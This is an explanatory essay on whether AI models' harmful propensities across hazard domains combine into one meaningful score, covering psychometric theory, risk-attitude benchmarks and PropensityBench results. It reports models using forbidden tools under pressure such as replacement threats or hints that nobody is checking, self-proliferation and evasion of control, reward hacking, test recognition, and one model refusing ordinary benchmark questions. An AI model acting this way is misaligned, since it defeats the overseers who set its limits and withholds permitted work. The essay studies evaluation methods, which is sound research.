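# Should a model's harmful tendencies across unrelated hazard domains be combined into one score?

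## What does it mean to combine harmful tendencies into one score?

AI developers and the outside evaluators who check their work test models for capability and propensity. Capability is what a model can do, such as finding a security flaw in a program. Propensity is how likely the model is to act in a given way in a given kind of situation. Evaluators now measure harmful propensities in several hazard domains, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, fraud and self-replication (a model copying itself onto other computers). Many then publish one aggregate score that combines the results. The meaning of this score depends on how the results in the separate domains relate to each other and on what its makers want it for.

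### Capability and propensity

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical account of capability in which a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Propensity concerns whether it would try. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be very good at finding the most productive allocation and still produce poor ones because it favours one gender or age group, a fault that more skill would not fix.

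A model's propensity to cause harm is different from its capability to do so. One model may know how to break into a server but never do so uninvited, while another may be willing to break in but lack the skill. The second model is still a concern because further training or better tools can supply the skill later. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI expects developers to examine their models' propensities as well as their capabilities when they look for sources of serious risk.

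To measure a model's propensity for harm, an evaluator has to give it a real choice. Suppose a model works as an agent, meaning that it acts through software tools, and has to fetch some old records from a company server. One of its two tools requests access through the normal channel, and the other takes over an administrator's account, which the instructions forbid. The model can operate both tools and either would do the job, so lack of skill can't explain its choice. If it makes the harmful choice in 30 of 200 trials like this, its harmful propensity in cybersecurity is 15%. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) scores models in essentially this way.

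With 200 trials, chance alone could easily move the 15% figure two or three points up or down. A bigger problem is that the figure depends on which situations the evaluator chose. If half of the trials had included a threatening message about a deadline, the rate might have been 25% for the same model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize propensity scores in general for shifting with the mix of situations in the benchmark, the fixed set of test tasks on which evaluators compare models. So 15% in cybersecurity and 15% in fraud need not be equally bad, even if the two crimes do equal damage, because the fraud test may have used milder situations.

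### From several rates to one

The simplest aggregate score is a plain average, which is the sum of the rates divided by the number of domains. The table below applies it to four invented models. Each row gives a model's domain profile, followed by its average.

| Harmful propensity (%) | Cybersecurity | Fraud | Biosecurity | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 40 | 13 | 21 |
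| Model B | 15 | 50 | 1 | 22 |
| Model C | 20 | 60 | 19 | 33 |
| Model D | 25 | 70 | 7 | 34 |
| Average of the four models | 17.5 | 55 | 10 | 27.5 |

The bottom row shows that these models commit fraud about three times as often as they break into computers. But the models are in the same order in the first two columns, from A (least harmful) to D (most harmful). So a difference in level between domains doesn't rule out a general tendency behind the misbehaviour. The difference might come from the models, or from a fraud test with more tempting scenarios, and either way it doesn't affect whether the same models come out worst each time.

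In biosecurity, by contrast, the average is fairly close to that of cybersecurity, but the order is different: B is the least harmful, followed by D, A and C. So the closeness of two domains' averages is not evidence for or against a shared tendency.

Correlation is the usual measure of the second fact, the agreement in order. It is 1 when two sets of results rise together along a straight line, 0 when no straight line helps to predict one from the other, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. In the table, the correlation is exactly 1 between cybersecurity and fraud and exactly 0 between either of them and biosecurity, though real results are never this neat. Correlation does not depend on levels, so if every model committed fraud 20 points less often, all three correlations would stay the same.

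When models' results in many domains correlate, the results may have a common source. A general factor is a single unobserved variable that would explain these correlations. Statisticians estimate it from the correlations and report the share of variance it accounts for, where variance is the amount by which models differ from one another. Suppose the three domains in the table are put on a common scale, so that each contributes one third of the variance. A single variable that places the models in the order A, B, C, D, at equal steps, then accounts for all the differences in cybersecurity and fraud and none in biosecurity, so its share of variance is two thirds.

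The 67% figure calls for some caution. A reader who saw only the statement "one factor explains 67% of the variance" would probably picture a tendency at work in all three domains, when it is at work in two and absent from the third. Even if the three domains were unrelated, the best single factor would still explain a third of the variance. Four models are also far too few for this kind of analysis. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building the indices that rank countries, warns against it whenever the sample is small compared with the number of indicators.

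### A trait or an index

There are two quite different things that an evaluator might mean by Model A's score of 21.

On the trait reading, the score estimates a general readiness to do harm in the model, and the three tests are three ways of measuring it. On the index reading, the score summarises three separate things that somebody has found it useful to add up. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, calls the first kind of measurement reflective and the second formative. The standard illustrations come from Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. Dominance is measured reflectively, since psychologists suppose that dominant people agree with questionnaire statements such as "I would make a good military leader" because they are dominant. Socioeconomic status is formative. Researchers compute it from income, education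 and neighbourhood, and a pay rise improves a person's status rather than resulting from it. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* points out that reading it as a trait would require believing in an unobserved quality that causes people to have more money and schooling. Gruijters and Fleuren (2017), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, compare reflective test results to smoke used to judge the size of a fire, and formative ones to the fire's fuel.

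The trait reading requires that harm rates in different domains rise and fall together across models. The trait should also account for all of that correlation, so among models with the same general readiness to do harm, a high rate in fraud should no longer predict a high rate in cybersecurity. The invented table fails the first requirement because its biosecurity rates don't rise and fall with the others.

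Passing would not settle the matter, however. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, notes that results can correlate because the tests share a method or a style of wording. If all three tests offer a forbidden tool under a deadline, models that misuse the tool under time pressure will do badly on all three, whatever their tendencies on fraud or pathogens. Borsboom and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which Wood had people toss coins and counted the tosses as answers to a test. The results fitted a standard one-trait model perfectly, even though the answers came from chance. Borsboom and colleagues also report a mathematical result that correlations alone cannot distinguish one continuous trait from a division into two types. A general factor of harmfulness could therefore mean that models vary by degrees, or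 that there are two kinds of model, perhaps those with thorough safety training and those without.

Even a genuine factor would describe how models differ from one another, without showing that a single mechanism inside any one of them produces its behaviour in every domain. Borsboom and colleagues argue this about people, and their argument also applies to models because it depends on the form of the data, in which many subjects are each tested once.

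A consumer price index is a familiar example of the other reading. As the IMF's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development* explains, statisticians first compute separate indices for narrow groups of goods and then take a weighted average, with weights that come largely from surveys of household spending. The index is still valid if rents go up while bread gets cheaper, because it measures the cost of a whole basket. But the weights have to be justified, and the justification depends on what the index is for. An index for adjusting pensions, for example, should arguably follow what pensioners buy. The IMF doubts that one index can serve all uses equally well, and some countries publish several.

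An evaluator who takes a plain average of three hazard domains gives them equal weights. The OECD handbook states that equal weighting is still weighting, and that weights are value judgements whatever method produces them. In the table, equal weights mean that one percentage point in fraud counts as much as one percentage point in biosecurity. A therefore comes out very slightly ahead of B, although A makes the harmful choice in biosecurity thirteen times as often. There is no household survey to settle what the weights should be. Some statisticians, whom the handbook calls non-aggregators, consider this arbitrariness reason enough to stop at a set of separate indicators without computing a total.

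The trait and index readings often have opposite practical consequences. On the trait reading, the biosecurity column is a poor measure of what cybersecurity and fraud have in common, so a test designer would be inclined to drop it. On the index reading, dropping it would be a mistake because the score would then measure something else, and Kruasom warns against deleting components on statistical grounds for this reason. The perfect correlation between cybersecurity and fraud is evidence of a shared trait, but it may be a problem for an index, because if the two tests pick up the same weakness, that weakness gets two thirds of the weight. The OECD handbook calls this double counting, and adds that correlation alone does not prove it, because two indicators may be correlated and still each belong in the index.

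The difference matters most for prediction. If a general trait exists, results in three domains help predict the result in a fourth that nobody has tested, such as self-replication. An index doesn't support that prediction, just as you can't work out the price of petrol from the prices of food and rent.

A score can also be mixed. Each domain's rate might reflect a real tendency specific to that domain, while the total only adds those tendencies up. Gruijters and Fleuren recommend this reading for a psychological questionnaire whose single general factor they reject, and it is a sensible default for hazard domains until someone shows that more is justified. Evaluators seldom say which reading they intend. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), psychometricians begin with a trait that they believe causes the answers, while the makers of AI benchmarks mostly want to rank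 models. Ranking is legitimate, but readers can easily mistake a ranking for a measurement. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HELM Safety, Stewart, Botter and colleagues argue that those who publish a score must justify the single-trait reading before anyone uses the score to compare models.

### Risk attitude is something else

One candidate for a general trait is willingness to take risks. Economists and psychologists use "risk attitude" to mean how readily an agent accepts an uncertain outcome in place of a certain one. This is different from harmfulness, although evaluators also call harmful behaviour "risky". Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate risk attitude with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these options pay $10, $15 and $5. An agent that cares only about the average payment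 takes the second option, a very cautious one takes the certain $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500.

A cautious agent can do harm. Suppose an agent handles a company's accounts and has to meet a savings target. It could negotiate with suppliers, which may or may not work, or it could quietly underpay many customers' refunds by a few cents each, which is certain to work and unlikely to be noticed. A cautious agent would favour underpaying the refunds, which is theft. A bold agent can also be harmless. For example, an agent searching for new battery materials might stake its whole computing budget on a single improbable compound and lose only the budget.

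Risk aversion and harmful propensity also differ in what counts as a good result. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model risk aversion as a trait that an agent can have too much or too little of, with an ideal range in between. For harmful propensity, the best rate is zero whenever a safe action is available and would do the job. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two concepts. Its collection of 28 propensities lists risk aversion next to the discounting of future rewards, and places Machiavellianism and psychopathy in a different group. The definitions don't settle whether less risk-averse models do more harm, so that has to be tested by experiment.

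Two questions remain. The first is whether AI models have a general trait of harmfulness, which is a question of fact. The second is whether someone making a decision about a model should rely on one number. Answering the first doesn't settle the second. Even if the trait exists, an official worried about pathogens would do better to look at the biosecurity rate itself. If it doesn't exist, a company choosing between four models still has to rank them, and may have good reasons for the weights it uses in a combined score.

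## Is willingness to take risks a general trait in models?

Risk attitude is a useful first case for the idea of a general trait, though it differs from harmful propensity. Psychologists have long debated whether people who take risks in one part of life also take them in others, and in 2026 several research groups studied the same question in AI models.

### The evidence from people

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked American students how likely they were to do risky things, such as bungee jumping or cheating on an exam, in five domains: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. Of the 116 students whose answers they compared across domains, none was cautious in all five and only four were bold in all five. Weber et al. concluded that risk-taking is highly domain-specific.

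This was a demanding test, however, because a student counted as bold in a domain only by scoring more than one standard deviation above the average, which about 15% did in each domain. If the domains had nothing in common, the expected number of students who were bold in five domains would be about 0.01, so finding four is a sign that the domains share something. The correlations between domains also suggest this. They averaged 0.44 among the first 560 students and 0.26 among a later 357 who answered a revised questionnaire.

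Much of the difference between domains came from how dangerous the students thought the activities were. Someone may climb mountains but avoid the stock market because she thinks investing is riskier. Once Weber and colleagues took perceived risks and benefits into account, 113 of the 116 students were averse or indifferent to risk in every domain. But the strength of a student's aversion in one domain did not predict its strength in another.

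Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking: 22 self-reports, nine measures from behavioural tasks such as gambles for money, and eight records of real habits such as smoking. They found a general factor. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which reuses the data, this factor accounts for 61% of the variance that the statistical model explains, and seven narrower factors account for the rest. People's scores on the general factor were stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months.

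But the factor came from people's self-reports. These correlated with each other at 0.20 on average, while behavioural tasks correlated at only 0.08 with each other and 0.06 with self-reports. This is a reason for caution when testing models, because most tests of models are behavioural tasks.

Later work has not settled the matter. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, found that a person's measured risk preference changes considerably with the method used. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures, found self-reports much more stable over time than behavioural tasks. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* compared a general questionnaire with questions about six separate domains, and found the general questionnaire worse at predicting how often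 people take risks.

### Separating belief from boldness

A model may choose a dangerous option because it is willing to take the risk or because it didn't notice the danger. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, designed their experiment to distinguish these two explanations. They gave six models, each from a different company, 100 trials in each of three tasks. In the first task, the model steered a drone past walls in a wind that it couldn't observe directly. In the second, it watched a simulated patient's vital signs and assigned one of five levels of urgency. In the third, it divided money among three assets, some more volatile than others. A hundred people did the same tasks.

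In every trial the model also rates the danger from 0 to 100. Suppose two models see the same patient, and one calls for immediate treatment while the other lets the patient wait. If the first rates the danger at 80 and the second rates it at 40, they disagree about the patient's condition. If both rate it at 80, they differ in risk attitude. Sun and colleagues therefore measure how a model's decisions depend on its own danger ratings, whether or not those ratings are accurate.

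They put all decisions on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). Ordered logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that fall into ranked categories, then gives the decision to expect from a model at each danger rating. This produces a curve that falls as the rated danger rises. The risk attitude score is the area under the curve:

AUC = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

Here x is the danger rating divided by 100 and E(x) is the expected decision. If a model's decisions fell linearly from 5 at no danger to 1 at maximum danger, its score would be 3. If they fell only to 2, its score would be 3.5, which is bolder. The steepness of the curve separately measures how strongly a model reacts to danger. The models ranked differently on steepness from task to task, so a general trait, if there is one, would have to show up in the area under the curve.

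The table shows each model's rank in each area, from 1 (most cautious) to 6 (boldest), and its total.

| Model | Drone | Triage | Investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |

Five of the six models rank in the same order of risk-taking in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, takes the most risk in the drone-piloting task and the least in the other two.

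Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and averages about 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. Sun and colleagues report W = 1.00 with p = 0.017, but they leave out Grok 4. With all six models included, the rank totals average 10.5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 97.5. If the three tasks had agreed perfectly, the totals would have been 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18, and the sum would have been 157.5. W is the ratio of the two sums, about 0.62. The usual chi-square approximation, which reproduces the published p-value for five models, gives p of about 0.10 for six. By the conventional 5% standard, the full set of models does not show agreement across the tasks.

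Chance is still a poor explanation for why the other five models fall in the same order. If someone ranked six models at random three times and could then drop whichever one made the rankings disagree, the remaining five would be in the same order all three times in only about one of 2,600 attempts. The agreement probably has a cause, though it need not be a general willingness to take risks.

One possible cause is how models use the rating scale. Two models could treat every patient identically, even though one habitually gives danger ratings 20 points higher. At any given rating, that model's patient is healthier, so its decision is more relaxed and it gets a bolder score. If it inflates its ratings in all three tasks, it will consistently score as bolder than the other model, even if it takes no more risks. This would be a shared-method effect of the kind Kruasom describes.

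The drone task also has flaws, so Grok 4's strange result may be due to the task as much as to the model. Sun and colleagues score caution by comparing moves up or down, which they treat as corrections for the wind, with moves towards the goal. But the wind pushes the drone only left or right, so moving up or down can't undo it and may be a way around a wall. The model also rates the danger after the flight, so the outcome could affect the rating. However, Grok 4 was erratic in triage too, where its most common decision at similar danger ratings made up only 66% of its answers, compared with at least 91% for each of the other models.

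Six models are enough to show that a pattern exists in some models, but too few to estimate well how common or strong it is. One exception in six is statistically compatible with a true exception rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%, and a correlation of 0.8 among six models could reflect a true correlation from about zero to 0.98. The human participants also ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models all fell within a narrow part of that range, so knowing that one model is consistently a little bolder than another may not help much in predicting what either will do.

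### Measuring risk attitude with one gamble

In November 2026, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, working with the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published a benchmark in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* that covers nine models and many more situations. It is based on the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent considers exactly as good as a gamble.

One of their gambles pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, for an average of 10. The researchers offer the model a choice between this gamble and a sure amount, which they vary from 5 to 15 tokens. If a model gambles when the sure amount is 7 but takes the sure amount when it is 8, its certainty equivalent is about 7.5, so it gives up 2.5 tokens of average payoff to avoid the uncertainty. The researchers ask each question 50 times, fit a curve to the share of answers that take the sure amount, and find where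 the curve crosses one half. A model that maximizes average payoff and takes the sure amount in a tie would have a measured certainty equivalent of 9.5.

To compare gambles over different goods, they convert the certainty equivalent into a position between the worse outcome L and the better outcome H:

u = (CE − L) / (H − L)

A value of 0.5 is neutral, and lower values indicate caution. The model in the example has u = 7.5/20, or 0.375. If a pension fund could return either 2% or 12%, a model that switched to a safe fund once it guaranteed 5.75% would also score 0.375.

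A low score in the pension story could come from the story or just from the numbers in it. Models react to numbers alone. Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of the average payoff to avoid a gamble when that average was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore gave each model a set of gambles with no story, at several sizes and spreads, and used the results to predict its score for any gamble. This prediction is the model's number-only baseline. The effect of a story is the difference between the model's actual score and its baseline.

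The researchers then tested the models in 21 situations, which they call cells. Eight use tokens and vary who benefits (the model itself, another AI or a human) and what the tokens provide, such as money or extra computing power. The other 13 are realistic short stories, or vignettes. Six of these are about human affairs such as medicine, farming and investment, and seven are about an AI's own position, including its computing power, access to tools and freedom from human review.

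The profile built from these results has three measures. Level is how cautious the model is on average. Domain sensitivity is how far the situations move it from its baseline. Transition is whether it switches from the gamble to the sure amount abruptly, between one offer and the next, or gradually, over several offers. A company that wants an AI to imitate a hesitant client might prefer a gradual transition, while one that wants predictability would prefer an abrupt one.

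Domain sensitivity is the measure most relevant to whether risk attitude is general. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each left their baseline in only one of the 21 cells, the investment story, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Claude Opus 5 left its baseline in nine of the 13 vignettes, always towards caution, and most strongly when its own autonomy, influence, energy or computing power was at stake. Llama 4 Maverick tended to become bolder when a story supplied the details. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 has no usable profile because it refused so many questions. In the autonomy story, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.

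An average over the 21 cells would describe GPT-5.6 well and Opus 5 badly. Opus 5 might look moderately cautious overall, but its average would poorly predict its choices when its own autonomy is at stake.

The benchmark also tests stability, meaning whether a model's answer stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the question or swapping the order of the options. One sentence in the published text mistakenly calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the other models. The stability table measures variation, so higher numbers mean less stability. Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, scoring 0.312 tokens on repeated runs of the same question, while GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all score below 0.04.

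### Consistency through arithmetic

The steadiness of GPT-5.6 and Gemini may not reflect a general risk attitude, although it looks like strong evidence for one. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these models may simply calculate the expected value of each option, meaning its average payoff, and pick the larger. A model that did this would make the same choice about crops as about hospital beds if the numbers were the same.

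Results from successive OpenAI models fit this explanation. The certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is almost exactly what the arithmetic gives. The models also became more stable over the same period. Earlier models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt showed all the sure amounts together or when they wrote out their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

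Context mattered much more for earlier models. It affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 cells, GPT-4o in 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 and DeepSeek V3 in five, but each of their successors in at most one.

The older models could generally do the arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other AI models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against the option with the higher expected value. Most of the models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of these cases and rarely got it wrong. The older ones more often based their choice on the story despite the expected value. Among answers that followed the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6.

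An earlier experiment fits this account. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), by researchers at the bank NatWest and University College London, found that GPT-4o was neutral towards risk by default when it evaluated bare gambles. Assigning it a different personality in the prompt could make it cautious or reckless.

Expected value does not explain everything. In some stories, a bad outcome had a drastic, stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. Models that were cautious in these stories stayed cautious however the researchers reworded the stories, shifting by only 0.01 to 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. In stories where a bad outcome just meant less of something, and the model had to decide how much that mattered, rewording produced shifts of 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is stable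 when one clear rule determines the choice, such as "take the higher average" or "never let the bridge close".

GPT-5.6 doesn't always choose the option with the higher average payoff either. It grew more cautious as the stakes rose, and at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid the gamble, even though the prompt stated the expected value. The trend also doesn't hold for every newer model, since GLM-5.2 chooses the option with the higher average less often than its predecessor did. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence in general, because a model may write down a calculation that did not determine its choice.

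Several of the newest models probably look so consistent on this benchmark mainly because they calculate expected values. That can't explain the results of Sun and colleagues, whose tasks don't state the odds and payoffs, but those results could reflect differences in how models use the rating scale rather than a general willingness to take risks.

Always choosing the option with the best average outcome is, in a sense, a very general risk attitude, and a customer who wants a predictable investment assistant may not care where the predictability comes from. But it is hard to treat as a trait that could support a combined score, because a general factor explains differences between models, and models that all follow the same rule hardly differ. The rule also requires numbers, and an agent deciding whether to bypass a security check is rarely told that there is a 50% chance of saving 20 minutes.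 If the consistency depends on having something to calculate, it may disappear in the situations that safety evaluators care about.

### Risk in repeated play

The arithmetic is much harder in poker. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players bet before they have seen all the cards. They recorded how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised the bet at the start. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself, then another 30 sessions against the other five models.

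The models had distinct styles. Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered 18% to 23%. Four of the six models played much the same way at mixed tables. GPT-5.4, already the boldest, became bolder, and Gemini, already the most cautious, became more cautious.

Rong and colleagues then raised the forced bets in three steps, from 10 chips to 200, while each player still started with 1,000. The share of hands Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by nearly five percentage points at each step. GPT-5.4 kept entering hands but made fewer raises, and Gemini barely changed. A single score for boldness would miss these differences, because two models could play alike at low stakes and differently at high ones.

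The experiment covers only poker, so it shows that a style can persist within one domain but not that it carries over to others. Unlike the triage task, it also doesn't separate belief from boldness. A model may enter many hands because it is willing to take risks, overrates its cards or plays well. Skill may explain GPT-5.4's play, since it won 31% of all hands at the mixed tables, where an equal share would be about 17%.

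The poker results can be roughly compared with those of Sun and colleagues because five model families appear in both experiments, though in different versions. Of these five, the GPT model took the most risks in both. But the Claude model, which was the most cautious of the five in all three of Sun's tasks, entered more poker hands than the Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models did. This change has several possible reasons, since both the versions and the game were new, but we would not expect it if willingness to take risks were a strong general trait.

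### From gambles to harmful acts

Even if a general risk attitude existed, it would matter for a combined harm score only if bold models also did more harm. Mikaelson and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to "more agentic and safety-relevant contexts", and they leave to future research whether risk profiles predict behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. They also cite Slama and colleagues (2026) and Gu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that the preferences a model states do not correlate strongly with what it does as an agent. An answer to a hypothetical gamble is close to a stated preference, so there is reason to doubt that such answers predict how a model will act.

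In people, taking risks with money is weakly linked to willingness to act unethically. Weber and colleagues had some of their students play a card game for real money in which they chose between a safe pile and a risky one. Students who chose the risky pile more often also said they were more likely to do unethical things such as cheating. The correlation was 0.24, so choices in the game accounted for only about 6% of the variance in those answers.

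The benchmark's gambles have other limits as a guide to harm. They all have even odds, whereas the greatest dangers usually involve a small chance of disaster. They also don't separate a dislike of uncertainty from a view about what the payoffs are worth. When Opus 5 chose the safe pension fund, it explained that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. A prudent human trustee might well give the same reason, even if he took risks with his own money.

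The problem is greatest in the stories about an AI's own position. In one, the model chooses how many of every 100 decisions it may make without human review. It can take a sure 14 or a gamble that gives either 80 or 10, which averages 45. Opus 5 took the 14. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash preferred the gamble even to a sure 34, because 45 is more. The benchmark scores Opus 5 as cautious and the other two as risk-neutral. But Opus 5 wrote that human oversight catches its errors and that it did not value independence for its own sake. If that was its real reason, the score reflects its attitude to oversight and may have little to do with its attitude to risk.

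A correlation between such scores and good conduct would prove little, because some of the questions already measure conduct. A fairer test would measure each model's risk attitude using gambles with no moral content, then compare it with how often the model picks a forbidden tool when a permitted one would do. It would also vary the chance of being caught. If risk attitude drives the behaviour, risk-averse models should use the forbidden tool less often than risk-seeking ones when they could be caught, and about as often when they could not.

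## Do models that misbehave in one hazard domain misbehave in the others?

Choices between gambles are at best indirect evidence about harm. A more direct test is to give the same models a chance to do harm in several domains and see whether the same ones behave worst in each. Sehwag and colleagues did this with PropensityBench, released in November 2025. It covers biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself, gathering resources and evading control.

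### How PropensityBench works

Each scenario gives a model a job, a task to complete and a set of software tools. One tool is safe and another is forbidden, as in the earlier company server example. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the damage it would do. The researchers generated the scenarios with AI models, had 54 reviewers check them for realism and coherence, and ended up with 979 scenarios.

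In a typical run, the model collects the information that the safe tool needs, calls the tool and gets an error. The safe tool always fails, and the run makes clear that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in the model's request. The forbidden tool doesn't need that information and works immediately. So the model can finish the task only by breaking the rule, and the safe choice is to leave the task unfinished.

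If the model gives up, or goes 12 turns without using the forbidden tool, it receives the next of 12 messages, each putting it under more pressure than the last. Under time pressure, the mildest message sets a deadline more than six months away and the strongest sets one less than an hour away. The senders also become more senior, from automated systems to executives and board members. The other five kinds of pressure are financial losses, shrinking resources, threats to replace the model, offers of more power, and hints that nobody is checking. Each scenario is run once with each kind of pressure, for a total of 5,874 runs. A run ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out, after at most 156 turns.

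A model fails a run if it uses the forbidden tool even once. Its failure rate in a domain is the share of runs it fails there. Its PropensityScore is the plain average of its four domain rates, so each domain counts equally, however many scenarios it has.

Because a single lapse fails the whole run, the score is much higher than a model's chance of misbehaving at any given stage. A model with a 5% chance of giving in at each of the 13 stages (the start and the 12 pressure messages) would fail about 49% of its runs. The average failure rate rose from 18.6% without any pressure messages to 46.9% with all of them. When asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time, so confusion about the rules doesn't explain the failures.

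### The results by domain

The 12 models date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to current systems. The rates are still useful for checking whether results in different domains are correlated. The table shows six of the models and the average of all 12.

| Failure rate (%) | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity | Self-proliferation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 10.5 |
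| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 21.2 | 12.2 |
| o4-mini | 4.3 | 10.3 | 31.3 | 17.4 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 70.7 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5 | 74.1 | 86.0 | 90.5 | 79.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 55.5 | 52.8 | 46.5 |

(The overall average is 46.5% here and 46.9% in the paper because the paper gives one model, Qwen 3 8B, a total of 75.2%, although its four domain rates average about 70%.)

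Sehwag and colleagues conclude that safety weaknesses are "not monolithic, but are highly domain-dependent". The models failed more often in cybersecurity and self-proliferation than in the other two domains. The researchers suggest that models know more about computers because they trained on so much code, which makes harmful shortcuts there easier to find. They also suggest that safety training may never have covered self-proliferation. In *Crumbling Under Pressure*, a short account for general readers, Sehwag and Siegel (2025) see the results as a guide to where developers should put targeted safeguards.

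### Different levels, same order

That conclusion is about levels. The ranking of the models, which is more relevant to whether there is a general tendency, hardly changes. The figures in the next three paragraphs are calculated from the domain rates of all 12 models and are not reported in the paper.

The six correlations between pairs of domains range from 0.92, for biosecurity and cybersecurity, to 0.98, for cybersecurity and self-proliferation. In every domain, o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have the three lowest rates. Qwen 2.5 32B is always fourth, o3-mini fifth and GPT-4o sixth.

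The 48 rates come from 12 models in four domains. About 87% of the variance among them comes from differences between the models' averages and about 10% from differences between the domains' averages. The remaining 3% comes from models doing better or worse in a particular domain than those averages predict.

A single general factor would also fit these data very well. With the four domains on a common scale, it accounts for about 97% of the variance, compared with the 25% it would account for if the domains were unrelated.

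Sehwag and colleagues are right that models fail more often in some domains than in others, but a model that fails often in one domain also fails often in the rest. General ability does not seem to explain this, because the models' totals had a correlation of only about 0.10 with their ratings on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots.

With only 12 models, however, a correlation of 0.92 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.98. The models also come from only five companies, so they are not independent. All three Gemini models, for example, have totals between 68% and 79%, so part of the correlation may arise because some companies trained their models more thoroughly than others to obey rules.

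### Why the last 3% matters

o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 have similar totals, 10.5% and 12.2%, but Sonnet 4 failed 21.2% of the self-proliferation runs and o3 failed 8.8%. Each figure is an average of three repetitions that differed by about a percentage point, so the gap is not noise. Someone who saw only the totals might reasonably treat the two models as equally safe. For a job where the model could copy itself to other machines, the difference in self-proliferation matters far more than the totals.

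The order of the three safest models even reverses between biosecurity and self-proliferation. In biosecurity, Sonnet 4 has the lowest rate, followed by o4-mini and o3. The gap between Sonnet 4 and o4-mini there is too small to mean much, but o3 is clearly the worst of the three in biosecurity and clearly the best in self-proliferation.

Such reversals can occur even when correlations exceed 0.9, because the correlations come mostly from the large gap between the best and worst models. Knowing that Gemini 2.5 Pro fails far more often than o3 in every domain doesn't help anyone who has already ruled out Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who deploy models in dangerous settings will mostly be choosing among the safest ones, and the total score is least informative for that choice.

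### One trait or one test?

The correlations may also arise because the tests in all four domains use the same procedure. A model that can't leave a task unfinished will do badly in all four, and one that recognises the setup as a test may do well in all four.

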